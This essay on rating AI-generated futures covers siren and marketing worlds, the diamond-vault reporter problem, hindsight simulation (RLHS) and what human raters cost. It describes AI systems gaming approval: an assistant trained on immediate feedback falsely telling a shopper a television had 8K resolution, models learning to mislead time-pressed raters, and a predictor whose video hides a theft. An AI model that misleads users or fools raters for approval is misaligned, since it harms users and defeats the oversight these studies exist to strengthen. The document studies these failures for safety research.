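Armstrong replied that a world with a low abortion rate differs from the world with the lowest, where nobody conceives and perhaps there are no people. In the car example, a powerful enough designer could remove the air. The reader then specified that birth control and abortion must be freely available, which excludes a world without conception. But Armstrong had meant that example only to illustrate how an incomplete list of wishes goes wrong, and he thinks a complete list is hard or impossible to write.

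The reader seems right about societies that resemble ours, where education and wealth improve many things at once. These correlations become less reliable as a search moves further from such societies, because a search for extremes tends to find the exceptions. Armstrong thinks a marketing world is most likely to go wrong through control of its inhabitants, because a world looks better if something can determine how everyone in it appears and behaves. A rater could check for this by asking whether anyone in the town is free to complain.

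### Searching less

Armstrong's remedy is to optimise less. He first suggests choosing at random among the worlds that people find acceptable, or choosing the best of a limited number. A commenter proposed taking the first acceptable world instead, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than choosing the best of a limited number. Siren worlds also pass as acceptable. With the proportions above, the first world to pass is a siren about 0.1% of the time, however many worlds are available, compared with 1% for the best of 10,000.

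He also suggests considering only futures that could follow from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to $2^{25}$ futures, or about 33.6 million. He thinks a marketing world is unlikely to be among so few, provided that none of the decisions creates an AI that tries to satisfy the inspectors. This requires marketing worlds to be very rare, because even if only one future in a million were a marketing world, there would be about 34 of them.

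These remedies don't help if misleading worlds are common. One reader pointed out that some futures will contain a powerful AI whose designers got its values slightly wrong, and that these might look like siren worlds and outnumber the good ones. If nine in ten of the worlds that pass were like this, the first to pass would have a 90% chance of being bad. Armstrong didn't offer a solution. He also conceded that accepting the first good-looking world from an evil AI would be at least as dangerous as accepting the best-looking one, since the AI chooses which worlds to show.

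Another reader described a future that causes harm when someone inspects it. The inspector looks at a predicted image of a random place on Earth. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has covered the planet with billboards that carry instructions for building it and persuasive arguments for doing so. The inspector reads one and follows the instructions. This is far-fetched, but a milder version could happen in an ordinary study. If a character in the story argues eloquently for the memory clinic, the story may change raters' opinion of memory deletion, and the researcher will record the new opinion as the one they held before reading.

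#### Can evaluation keep up with search?

The post was partly a response to a proposal by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, to define what is good by describing an idealised process of human reflection. Christiano asked in the comments why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. He argued that if there is enough computing power to examine every possible world, some of it could be used to judge them. He added that his proposal used exhaustive search only to find formal descriptions of physics and human brains, not to find good worlds.

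Armstrong answered that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, whereas an equally powerful evaluation would require solving the problem of specifying human values. Christiano didn't accept this, because the process in his proposal is hypothetical and doesn't assume an AI for either the search or the evaluation. Armstrong's concern applies to human raters whether or not it applies to idealised processes, because developers can make a generator a thousand times faster without people reading any faster.

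Some readers disliked the whole approach. One was horrified that anyone would respond to a flawed description of our values by pursuing that description less effectively. Armstrong largely agreed in a later comment that carefully modelling our uncertainty about our values and then optimising might be better, though he thought some limit on optimisation could still be useful.

The most practical suggestion in the comments is to measure the problem by giving the search only half of the researchers' criteria and checking how often its results also satisfy the other half. For example, researchers could select towns for their residents' happiness and safety, then have people rate how those towns treat outsiders and dissenters. If ratings on the withheld criteria get worse as the search gets larger, the researchers know they are selecting towns that only appear good. The test would still miss criteria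 that nobody thought of, but it needs no theory of human values and would work with today's generators.

### From possible worlds to generated futures

One commenter objected that nobody can search through possible universes. Armstrong replied that people may one day ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, take a quick look and approve or reject it. That is much closer to rating a generated future than a search through universes is.

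The search stays small if people rate every future themselves. The 234 raters in the study by Barnett and colleagues couldn't have read a million stories, but a value model could score that many, so fitting one makes a large search possible. The value model's mistakes then have the same effect as an inspector's blind spots. ReQueST's high-reward queries can correct mistakes that a rater recognises, but they can't correct a high score for a siren world, because the rater approves of it too.

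A generator can also learn to write futures that win approval if a developer trains it on raters' scores, even if no one searches through its output. Written futures are especially easy to embellish because an author can describe a whole town as contented in one sentence, while making a physical town look that way would require someone to build and maintain the disguise.

The siren worlds in the thought experiment contain suffering that nobody sees, whereas anything a 300-word story leaves out is undecided. A flattering story about the clinic is therefore harmless in itself. It becomes dangerous when someone tries to build the town it describes and has to fill in the rest, or when a value model learns from the story's high rating to give high scores to towns that fit the description.

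### When the camera looks fine

In a siren world, the raters see only part of the future. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examines a case in which even the part they see is misleading.

An AI protects a diamond in a vault. The vault's controls are too complicated for people to operate, so a model predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A search then looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and put a picture of it in front of the camera, which can look identical on video.

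A more accurate prediction wouldn't help, because the camera really will show what looks like a diamond. The search can make theft more likely. Suppose that 2% of the sequences keep the diamond safe and 0.1% replace it with a picture. A sequence chosen at random from those that look fine is safe about 95% of the time. But if the picture is always a little sharper than the real view, a search for the best-looking video will choose a sequence in which the diamond is stolen.

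The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since its prediction has to account for someone putting a picture in front of the lens. The report discusses how to train a second component, a "reporter", that answers questions about what the predictor has represented. One possible reporter translates the predictor's information truthfully. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers in every case that people can check, so training on those cases may produce either one, just as ordinary comparisons fitted both value models for the memory clinic. The report considers many training strategies and describes a way each could fail.

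This matters for generated futures if the generator has information that doesn't appear in its output. A simulator trained on recordings of a vault might have such information, but for a generated town in 2080, there may be no hidden fact to ask about. If an interactive simulator shows a rater a smiling patient leaving the clinic, the model may have generated the smile without representing anything about how the patient feels.

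### Hindsight simulation

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) address a narrower version of the problem, which lets them test their solution. An assistant gives advice, the user makes a decision, and the consequences come later. Developers often collect ratings at the end of the conversation, when the user can only guess how the decision will turn out. An assistant that learns from these ratings can raise them by making the user too optimistic.

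In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulator generates a likely outcome of the user's decision, and the rater sees it before giving feedback.

The underlying argument compares two quantities. Let $s$ be the actual state of affairs when the conversation ends, such as whether a television has the feature the user needs. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind and $\theta$ the user's preferences. $EU(s, z; \theta)$ is the utility that a user in that state of mind can expect from then on, with later rewards discounted. The foresight value is

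$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

and the hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

The foresight and hindsight values differ only in whose beliefs about $s$ they use. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs $b$, which depend on what the assistant has told them. The hindsight value uses the simulator's beliefs $P^W$, which the assistant's claims can't change if developers leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The advice still affects the user's decision, because $z$ also appears inside $EU$, so the assistant can earn a better score by helping the user choose well.

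Suppose an assistant advises patients at the memory clinic. A successful deletion is worth 1 to the patient, a regretted one is worth −1, and the simulator estimates a 60% chance of success. If the assistant reports 60%, the patient expects a value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If it claims 95%, the patient expects 0.9. Ratings based on the patient's expectations would reward this exaggeration, whereas ratings based on simulated outcomes would average 0.2 for each patient who goes ahead, whatever the assistant claimed.

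Exaggeration wouldn't raise the average even if the simulator were wrong. If the simulator gave an 80% chance of success, the average would be 0.6 whether or not the assistant exaggerated. This is why Liang and colleagues argue that outcomes can even come from the assistant's own model, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the user.

### The shop experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated online shop. A customer chooses among three products of the same type, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement. Each product has a price and eight features, and the description of each feature can be positive, negative or unspecified. The assistant can see the full table of features, but the customer has to ask. In some versions the customer can't see the prices either.

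The true utility of a visit is

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price that meets the requirement}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A has it and costs $1,860, option C has it and costs $1,438, and option B costs $1,010 but has no stated resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores $1{,}438 / 1{,}860 \approx 0.77$. An assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

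No people gave feedback during training, although the paper calls the ordinary method reinforcement learning from human feedback. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes, and judged which of two shops had given better service. The assistants were smaller Llama models. These are the results for one of them, Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

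| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| after outcomes from the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| after outcomes from the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but at least 71% of them must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, because no purchase can score below −1. They would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, their utility was positive but still low.

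Using the assistant's own model as the simulator worked nearly as well, even though it simulated outcomes less accurately. The 0.06 gap in utility is not much larger than the reported uncertainty. In this task, most of the benefit seems to come from separating the outcomes from the advice rather than from having an especially good simulator. But the task was easy to simulate, because the simulator only had to determine whether a product met a requirement, and a table listed the features.

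The same pattern appeared in a restaurant guide and a course adviser. The benefits also extended a little beyond the training task. After training only on the shop, the assistant's average accuracy on a set of tests for fabricated information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

#### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States shop with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. In each of ten scenarios, ten people used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and the assistant's answers had been prepared in advance. Each person decided what to buy, if anything, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose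 whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

Customers surveyed at the end of the conversation would have reported practically the same satisfaction with both assistants. These early ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the one trained with hindsight. This suggests that customers could judge the service better when the assistant was more truthful.

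This is good evidence that hindsight training produced better advice, but it doesn't show how people rate simulated outcomes. The buyers learned the true outcome from the table of features, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe a simulation, as someone rating a simulated town in 2080 would.

A separate study supports using a language model as judge. In each of ten scenarios, 30 people compared two shops, and the majority always preferred the same one as the model. Ten matches out of ten is still compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The result also may not carry over to memory deletion, because people disagree much more about that than about which shop served a customer better.

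### What the proof assumes

The appendix to *RLHS* contains a theorem about how much of the future a rater needs to see. It assumes that the reward at each step stays within fixed limits, from $\underline r$ to $\bar r$, and that a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. It also assumes that raters choose between two outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, apart from a constant that sets how consistent they are. If the rater sees $N$ steps, the difference in value between two outcomes is then off by at most

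$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

This error shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so a long enough simulation gives nearly the same feedback as seeing the entire future. The length needed depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose each step is a year and the best and worst years differ by 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, keeping the error below 0.05 requires simulating 50 years. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for someone who cares nearly as much about next year as about this one, it requires 756 years. The bound describes the worst case, and a shorter simulation would often be enough. In the shop, a single step revealed everything that mattered.

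The theorem covers only the error from stopping the simulation early. It assumes that what the rater sees is accurate, and it doesn't prove that the assistant has no incentive to mislead. The claim that the assistant has no such incentive depends on keeping the simulator's beliefs independent of the conversation.

### How far hindsight simulation carries over

The shop had a table of true features, so Liang and colleagues could calculate the utility of every purchase and show that the ratings had improved. They could still collect ratings after a simulated outcome for the town in 2080, but they would have no true utility to compare those ratings with.

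Independence removes the incentive to exaggerate, but an assistant can still benefit from the simulator's errors. In the clinic example, suppose that ordinary therapy is worth 0.4 to a patient and deleting the memory is worth 0.2, but the simulator estimates the value of deletion at 0.6. Training will then favour an assistant that recommends deletion, and its patients will be worse off even if it describes the simulator's estimate honestly. Liang and colleagues are right that the assistant gains nothing by distorting the simulator's errors, but it does gain by steering people towards the choices where those errors are most favourable, much as a large search finds the worlds that raters overrate. The number of such errors it can find grows with the number of options.

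Misleading futures are harder to notice when the same model is both the assistant and the simulator. If the model wrongly treats deleting a memory as harmless, it will recommend deletion and then simulate a contented patient. Leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt doesn't help, because the same error causes both the bad recommendation and the false outcome.

Ratings can also mislead when raters see only part of the outcome. Buyers in the shop study learned whether the product met their requirement, but not whether a cheaper one would have done so too, and people who bought nothing got no new information. An assistant trained on such limited information could recommend overpriced products or talk people out of good purchases without lowering its ratings. Liang and colleagues report that showing raters the full set of outcome information brought ratings and utility closer together,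 but raters can't be shown every outcome for a society. If they see only a contented patient, training does not discourage the assistant from harming the patient's family. Hindsight simulation then has the same problem as the camera in the vault, because raters can't judge what they aren't shown.

The method also treats the user's preferences as fixed. A siren world works partly by changing what the inspector thinks is good, and this effect grows as the inspector sees more of that world. An assistant that persuaded patients not to care about their past would get high ratings even if the patients forgot it.

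Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not capture processes with many stages, and they suggest simulations that adapt as the situation develops. For rating whole societies, it seems more important to keep the simulator separate from the system being rewarded, since that separation made the shop experiment work. There, training rewarded the assistant for its advice and did not reward the simulator for high ratings. When people rate a generated future, they rate the simulator's own output. If a developer then trains the simulator on those ratings, it learns to produce outcomes that people like to see.

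The ratings should therefore train only the value model, not the generator. Even then, the generator will usually favor text that people like, because most language models have already been trained on human preferences. Researchers could also commission some futures from critics of the clinic and show them alongside the generated ones. This would at least give raters an account by someone who wasn't trying to make the town look good.

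## What generation and rating cost, and how much a rater can take in

Most safeguards against misleading ratings give people more to read, such as several drafts of each future, a separate story for every outcome, or accounts written by critics of the memory clinic. A language model can write all of this for a few dollars, but people's reading time still limits how many futures a study can cover and how long each one can be.

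### The price of one rated future

Suppose a draft costs $g$ dollars to generate and $s$ to screen, and a share $a$ of the drafts pass. Each of $n$ raters reads $L$ words at $v$ words a minute, spends $q$ minutes answering questions, and earns $W$ dollars an hour. One rated future then costs

$$C = \frac{g+s}{a} + n\left(\frac{L}{v}+q\right)\frac{W}{60}$$

For their study of the AI Act, Barnett and colleagues paid each rater $3.25 to rate three pairs of stories. The median rater took about 14 minutes, so the pay was about $14 an hour. Six raters rated each of the 117 pairs, and the 234 payments total about $760, or $6.50 per pair. Any commission for the recruitment platform would be extra.

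Reading probably took about half of those 14 minutes. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute and non-fiction, which has longer words, at 238. At the fiction rate, six 300-word stories take about seven minutes. That left about seven minutes for 24 scores, the attention checks and the instructions, or less than 18 seconds per score.

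The $760 doesn't include the researchers' own time. Two of them checked all 150 original pairs by hand. If both read every story, this took them a combined 11.5 hours or so, compared with about 55 hours for the raters.

A scenario of 10,000 words would take 38 minutes to read at the fiction rate and 42 at the non-fiction rate. Paying six raters $14 an hour to read it would cost $54 or $59. The table compares the scenario with one of the short pairs. It assumes that two screeners, paid the same wage as the raters, read every draft and that 78% of drafts pass, the share of the 150 pairs that ended up in the study.

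| | Pair of 300-word stories | One 10,000-word scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $0.06 | $0.68 |
| Screening by two people | $1.38 | $23 |
| Six raters | $6.50 | $54 (reading time only) |
| Total | about $8 | about $78 |

The generation costs are based on the list prices of the most expensive models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 10,000-word scenario is about 13,300 tokens and costs 53 cents. The same scenario would cost 13 cents with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and less than a cent with GPT-6 Luna at the price in Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026).

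The actual cost can be higher because providers charge for the reasoning a model does before it answers, and Fable 5.2's reasoning can't be turned off. If it used 30,000 tokens of reasoning to plan the scenario, the cost would rise to $1.73, which is still about 3% of what the raters earn.

Cheaper models would therefore hardly change the total, since even free generation would save less than 1% of the $78. Prices have been falling quickly. OpenAI cut the output price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $6 to $1.20 per million tokens on 30 July 2026, the steepest cut reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than the model it replaced in November, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*.

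Even very short texts can need a lot of human judgement. In the study with six brainstorming agents, Fröhling and colleagues paid at most about seven cents for each of the three steps in a run, so all 120 runs cost no more than about $25. The number of different risks levelled off after about 20 runs per technology, so generating more would have added little. 170 experts then made 2,331 assessments of the agents' risks, each with 13 answers, or about 30,000 answers in total. The seven senior specialists also gave interviews of 45 to 90 minutes each.

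#### How many raters are enough?

Six raters per pair are too few to say much about any one pair. In the AI Act study, the change in severity between the two versions had a standard deviation of 1.01 points. If the ratings of a single pair vary about as much, the average of six has a standard error of

$$\frac{1.01}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.41$$

That is larger than the average fall of 0.38 across the whole study. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 102 raters, costing $110 for a pair of short stories and about $1,830 for two scenarios of 10,000 words. Averages over many pairs are much more precise, so a study with a fixed budget usually does better to spread its raters over more futures, unless someone has to decide about one particular future.

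Training a value model requires even more ratings. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the leanings that two reward models had inherited from pretraining. Their pairs were chatbot replies, so the number is only a rough guide. Counting only reading time, with one rater per comparison, 100,000 comparisons would cost about $54,000 for 300-word stories and $1.8 million for 10,000-word scenarios.

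### Video, interactive worlds and simulators

With video, generation can replace rating as the larger expense. Six people paid $14 an hour each to watch the same recording cost a total of 2.3 cents per second, so generation costs more than rating if it exceeds 2.3 cents per second of video.

Generating video has cost much more than paying people to watch it. Google charged 40 cents per second for Veo 3, with sound, after a price cut in September 2025. At that price, a five-minute tour of the memory clinic would have cost $120 to generate and $7 for six people to watch. The price of generation would have to fall by 94% to match the cost of viewing. Text prices have fallen that much before, so the 2025 price may not be a good guide to what researchers will pay for newer models.

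The limit is lower for interactive sessions, because every rater needs a newly generated world. Generation becomes the larger expense once it costs more than 0.4 cents per second, or $14 an hour. Google sells Genie 4 by monthly subscription rather than by the minute, so a direct comparison is difficult. The subscription cost $250 a month at its launch in 2025. At that price, a researcher would have to run 214 five-minute sessions a month before the raters cost as much as the simulator, assuming the terms allowed it.

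This is another reason to have one person explore and several others watch the recording. With one explorer and five viewers, researchers need to generate only one session, instead of the six they would need if everyone explored separately.

Researchers who build their own simulator do most of the work before rating begins. In the 3D version of ReQueST, 20 contractors each spent eight hours recording exploration for the simulator, 160 hours in total, while rating took only ten hours. If the same simulator served ten tasks, each task would account for 16 hours of exploration, much closer to the time spent on rating.

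It isn't clear how long each rating took. Rahtz and colleagues state that a contractor needed about 90 seconds to sketch the rewards for one clip, which would come to 17.5 hours for 700 sketches. But they also report eight hours for 500 sketches in the first round and two hours for 200 in the second. Those totals average 58 and 36 seconds per sketch, or 51 seconds overall. The contractors may have become faster with practice, or the 90 seconds may be a rough estimate.

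Both figures are large for the amount of footage the contractors watched. Each clip had 50 frames, which is less than one second of play, since 900 frames last about 15 seconds. At the same pace per frame, sketching a five-minute visit at 24 frames per second would take between two and four hours. Rating every frame gives a value model much more information than a single score at the end, but it is practical only for short clips.

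Only one contractor did the sketching in each round, which kept the cost low but meant the researchers couldn't measure how much people disagree. Disagreement hardly matters when people are judging the distance to an apple, but if they were rating a town where people delete their memories, we could infer little about anyone else's values from one person's ratings.

### How much of a long future people notice

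The 38-minute estimate for a long scenario assumes that raters read at an ordinary pace and stay attentive, but neither is certain. *The Myth of Normal Reading* points out that people read differently for different purposes, and that average speeds vary widely even between standard reading tests.

Looking for mistakes slows people down. Brysbaert describes a test in which students marked a word that didn't fit in each paragraph of about 52 words. Students read 154 words a minute when the test was given in 1928 and 130 when it was given in 1978. At those speeds, a 10,000-word scenario takes 65 to 77 minutes, and six raters cost $91 to $108. These are probably high estimates, because the paragraphs were more difficult than most stories. But a researcher who wants raters to notice a future's contradictions as well as judge it should expect to pay for more time than ordinary reading takes.

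Payment per task encourages people to skim. Most adults read fiction at 200 to 320 words a minute. At a flat fee of $9 for the long scenario, readers at the slow end of this range would earn $11 an hour and those at the fast end $17. Someone who skimmed the text in ten minutes would earn $54 an hour.

The two novelists who missed most of the planted errors in long stories would have had to read more than 1,600 words a minute to finish 200 stories of about 8,000 words each in two eight-hour days. Brysbaert cites a review which concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

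#### What time limits do

Pang, Parrish and colleagues tested the effect of a strict time limit in *QuALITY* (2022), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens. People with plenty of time answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Others had the text in front of them but only 45 seconds per question, and could answer only about half. Skimming and searching for keywords were often not enough.

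Time pressure also makes it harder to resist a persuasive answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human approval made the model better at convincing them, but not better at the task. On questions about long texts, people accepted the trained model's wrong answers 24% more often than the original model's.

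Ratings of the town in 2080 have no correct answers, unlike the tasks in these experiments, but the same thing could easily happen there. Suppose the story mentions on page 20 that the clinic reports everyone who refuses a deletion. A rater who skims may miss this and give the town an 8, and a value model would learn that people don't mind the reporting.

#### Agreement about long texts

Long texts also make it harder for raters to agree. In *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), people judged whether long summaries were faithful to their sources. When they judged each clause separately instead of giving the whole summary one score, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points. Some of the disagreement over whole summaries must therefore have come from the difficulty of combining many small judgements into one.

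But high agreement can also mean that all six raters skimmed the story and rated its cheerful ending. Researchers could test for this by putting the same disturbing fact near the beginning, middle or end of different versions of a scenario and comparing the scores. If the fact affects the scores less when it is in the middle or in a longer text, the ratings partly measure attention. No one seems to have published an experiment like this with generated futures.

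### Whether a person read it at all

Barnett and colleagues recruited only raters who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more. They also included attention checks, such as asking whether people agreed that they live on sunlight alone. They excluded the 15 of 249 recruits (6%) who failed at least two checks.

These checks detect people who click without reading the questions, but someone could pass them without reading the story. If a tenth of the remaining raters had ignored the stories and given both versions scores unrelated to their content, the differences between versions would shrink by about a tenth on average. The measured fall in severity of 0.38 would then correspond to a true fall of about 0.42.

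Workers who use language models to answer are a more serious problem, because their answers look attentive. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this by about half. Clicking on a five-point scale takes less effort than writing a summary, so fewer people may cheat when rating short stories, but a 40-minute scenario makes cheating much more tempting.

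Software can now also complete a survey on its own. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. This result doesn't show how many participants use such software, but a low failure rate is no longer good evidence that raters are human. The 6% in the AI Act study would be much harder to interpret if someone repeated the study today.

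A larger sample reduces the noise from raters who click at random, but it doesn't correct for raters who submit a language model's answers, because those answers all push the ratings in the same direction. This would be particularly damaging in a study of generated futures. If a rater secretly used a model similar to the one that wrote the story, the researcher would record the models' shared preferences as human values.

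The best protection against raters using language models is probably to have some people read and rate under supervision in person, and compare their scores with those from the online group. Supervised sessions cost more, but even 30 of them might reveal a large difference. Questions about details of the story can identify people who skimmed it, but a rater could easily answer them with a language model.

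### Rating segments

The simplest way to make a long future manageable for raters is to divide it into segments. If a 10,000-word scenario is split into ten equal segments, each takes about four minutes to read, which is short enough for an ordinary online task. This reduces the burden on each rater but not the total cost, because getting six ratings per segment still requires 60,000 words of reading, the same as having six people read the whole scenario.

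To save money, researchers have to leave some segments unrated. *LongEval* found that faithfulness scores based on half of the clauses ranked summaries in almost the same order as scores based on all of them, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This works because one clause can be right or wrong independently of the next, which isn't true of the parts of a hypothetical future.

Suppose that in every segment about the town, 3% of the remaining residents stop being able to recognise an old friend. Nobody would notice much difference between one segment and the next. After 20 segments, the share who can still recognise one has fallen to

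$$0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$$

A rater who reads only segment 12 may assume the town has always been like this. A short summary of the earlier segments would help, but the rater would then depend on whoever wrote it. A better compromise is to have most people rate single segments and a few read and rate the whole future. If those few give much lower scores than the segment average, the segment ratings are missing something important that shows only across segments.

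### Summaries, with the full text available

Summaries save far more. A 500-word summary takes less than two minutes to read, so six raters cost about $2.70 instead of the $54 it costs to have them read the full text. If each rater also reads 1,000 words of the full text, the cost rises to about $8.

The model that writes the summary then determines what most raters see. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people to check 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of books they had already read. The work covered 26 books and cost $5,200. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the state of characters, and finding them often required indirect reasoning about the story. Automatic checkers didn't find them reliably. The summaries also gave too much weight to the end of the books.

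These models are from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Summaries that emphasise the ending would still be a problem for generated futures. Many models tend to end stories with a reconciliation, so these summaries would make a future seem even more harmonious than the full text does.

Access to the full text helps only if people use it. Suppose one passage of the scenario describes how the clinic treats people who refuse, and the summary omits it. If each rater opens a random tenth of the text, any one of them has a 10% chance of finding the passage. The chance that at least one of six does is

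$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

Even then, five of the six scores would normally be based on the flattering version. The researcher would do better to assign raters randomly chosen extra passages than to let them follow links in the summary, since those links lead to what the model selected as important. Raters should also be able to report something the summary left out, so that the researcher can show it to the others before they score.

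### Critiques written by models

A critique points out problems that a rater might miss. At November 2026 prices, a leading model can read a 10,000-word scenario and write a one-page critique for about 15 cents, not counting any reasoning the model does first. Reading 300 words of critique takes each rater about a minute, which adds $1.60 to the cost of paying six raters.

The best evidence comes from tasks with correct answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model to critique code. Its critiques of naturally occurring errors were preferred to human ones in 63% of comparisons, but the model also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

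*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could answer questions about long stories they weren't allowed to read. Two models argued for opposing answers and quoted from the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate, and the debate took far less time to read than the story.

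A critic can do more harm when the question is about values. The rater can check the text if a critic points out that the residents on page 3 remember a funeral they erased from their memories on page 1. But if the critic argues that deleting memories degrades people, the rater may adopt its opinion, and the rating will partly measure how persuasive the critic was. Two critics with opposing views would balance this only if they were equally persuasive.

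Researchers should therefore restrict critiques to facts about the story and require a quotation for each point. They can also have people rate the future before and after reading the critique. A large change shows that the critique affected the rating, but researchers still have to find out whether it pointed out a passage the rater had missed or changed the rater's mind about memory deletion.

### Comparing pairs

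Pairwise comparison saves time on answering but not on reading. To compare two 10,000-word scenarios, a rater would read for 77 minutes before making a single choice, and by then may remember the first scenario only vaguely.

Having the same person judge both versions does have a statistical advantage, and the AI Act study allows a rough estimate of its size. Severity scores had a standard deviation of 1.08 for the original stories and 1.09 for the rewrites. If the two sets of scores were unrelated, their difference would have a standard deviation of

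$$\sqrt{1.08^2 + 1.09^2} \approx 1.53$$

The actual figure was 1.01. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of this figure, so the paired design needed only about 43% as many. Part of the saving came from comparing two versions of the same story, so using the same rater accounts for somewhat less than all of it.

This advantage doesn't require a forced choice, because raters in that study scored both versions. Their scores also show whether they found either one acceptable. Forced choices seem most useful when raters have no clear idea of what a score of 4 means, and for short texts that they can see side by side.

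For long futures, researchers could save more time by changing only one thing between two versions. The rater reads the town with the clinic once, then sees a second version with the 500 changed words marked. Reading the changes takes two minutes instead of 38. The method fails when the change should affect everything else. If the residents stop deleting memories in chapter 1 but chapters 2 to 20 stay the same, the second version probably isn't believable.

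### Language models as substitute raters

A leading model can read a 10,000-word scenario and return a score for about 11 cents, not counting the cost of any reasoning. A person costs about $9 for the same task. The difference is large enough that researchers will use models for at least some of the ratings, so it matters what they lose by not using people.

Disagreement is one of the first things lost when language models replace human raters. Fröhling and colleagues had three people classify 75 consequences as risks, benefits or unclear, then gave the same task to three language models from two developers. Agreement was 0.73 among the people and 0.91 among the models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also matched the people's majority judgments well. This consistency is useful for sorting risks from benefits, but it can hide divisions among people when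 the goal is to learn about their values. A town that half the residents love and half hate would look uncontroversial.

Cheap model ratings can still be useful alongside human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make an estimate more precise by combining many model predictions with a smaller human sample that corrects their errors. To estimate the average rating of a large set of futures, a researcher has a model score all of them and people score a random subset. The researcher then subtracts the model's average error on the subset from its overall average.

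How much this saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between model and human ratings across futures. If model ratings are practically free and the researcher gives them the best possible weight, then for the same precision

$$\frac{\text{human ratings needed with the model}}{\text{human ratings needed without it}} \approx 1 - \rho^2$$

A correlation of 0.8 reduces the human ratings needed to 36%. A correlation of 0.5 reduces them only to 75%, and 0.2, roughly what the digital twins of real people achieved, only to 96%. Models may do better at predicting the average rating of a future, which is easier than predicting one person. But judging the twins by their 75% accuracy would greatly overstate how much human work they could replace.

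The correction is valid only if the futures that people rate are a random sample of all the futures being studied. If people rate 300 stories set in 2029, the correction isn't guaranteed to be valid for models' ratings of stories set in 2080. People also need to rate some of the unfamiliar futures, which take them longest to understand.
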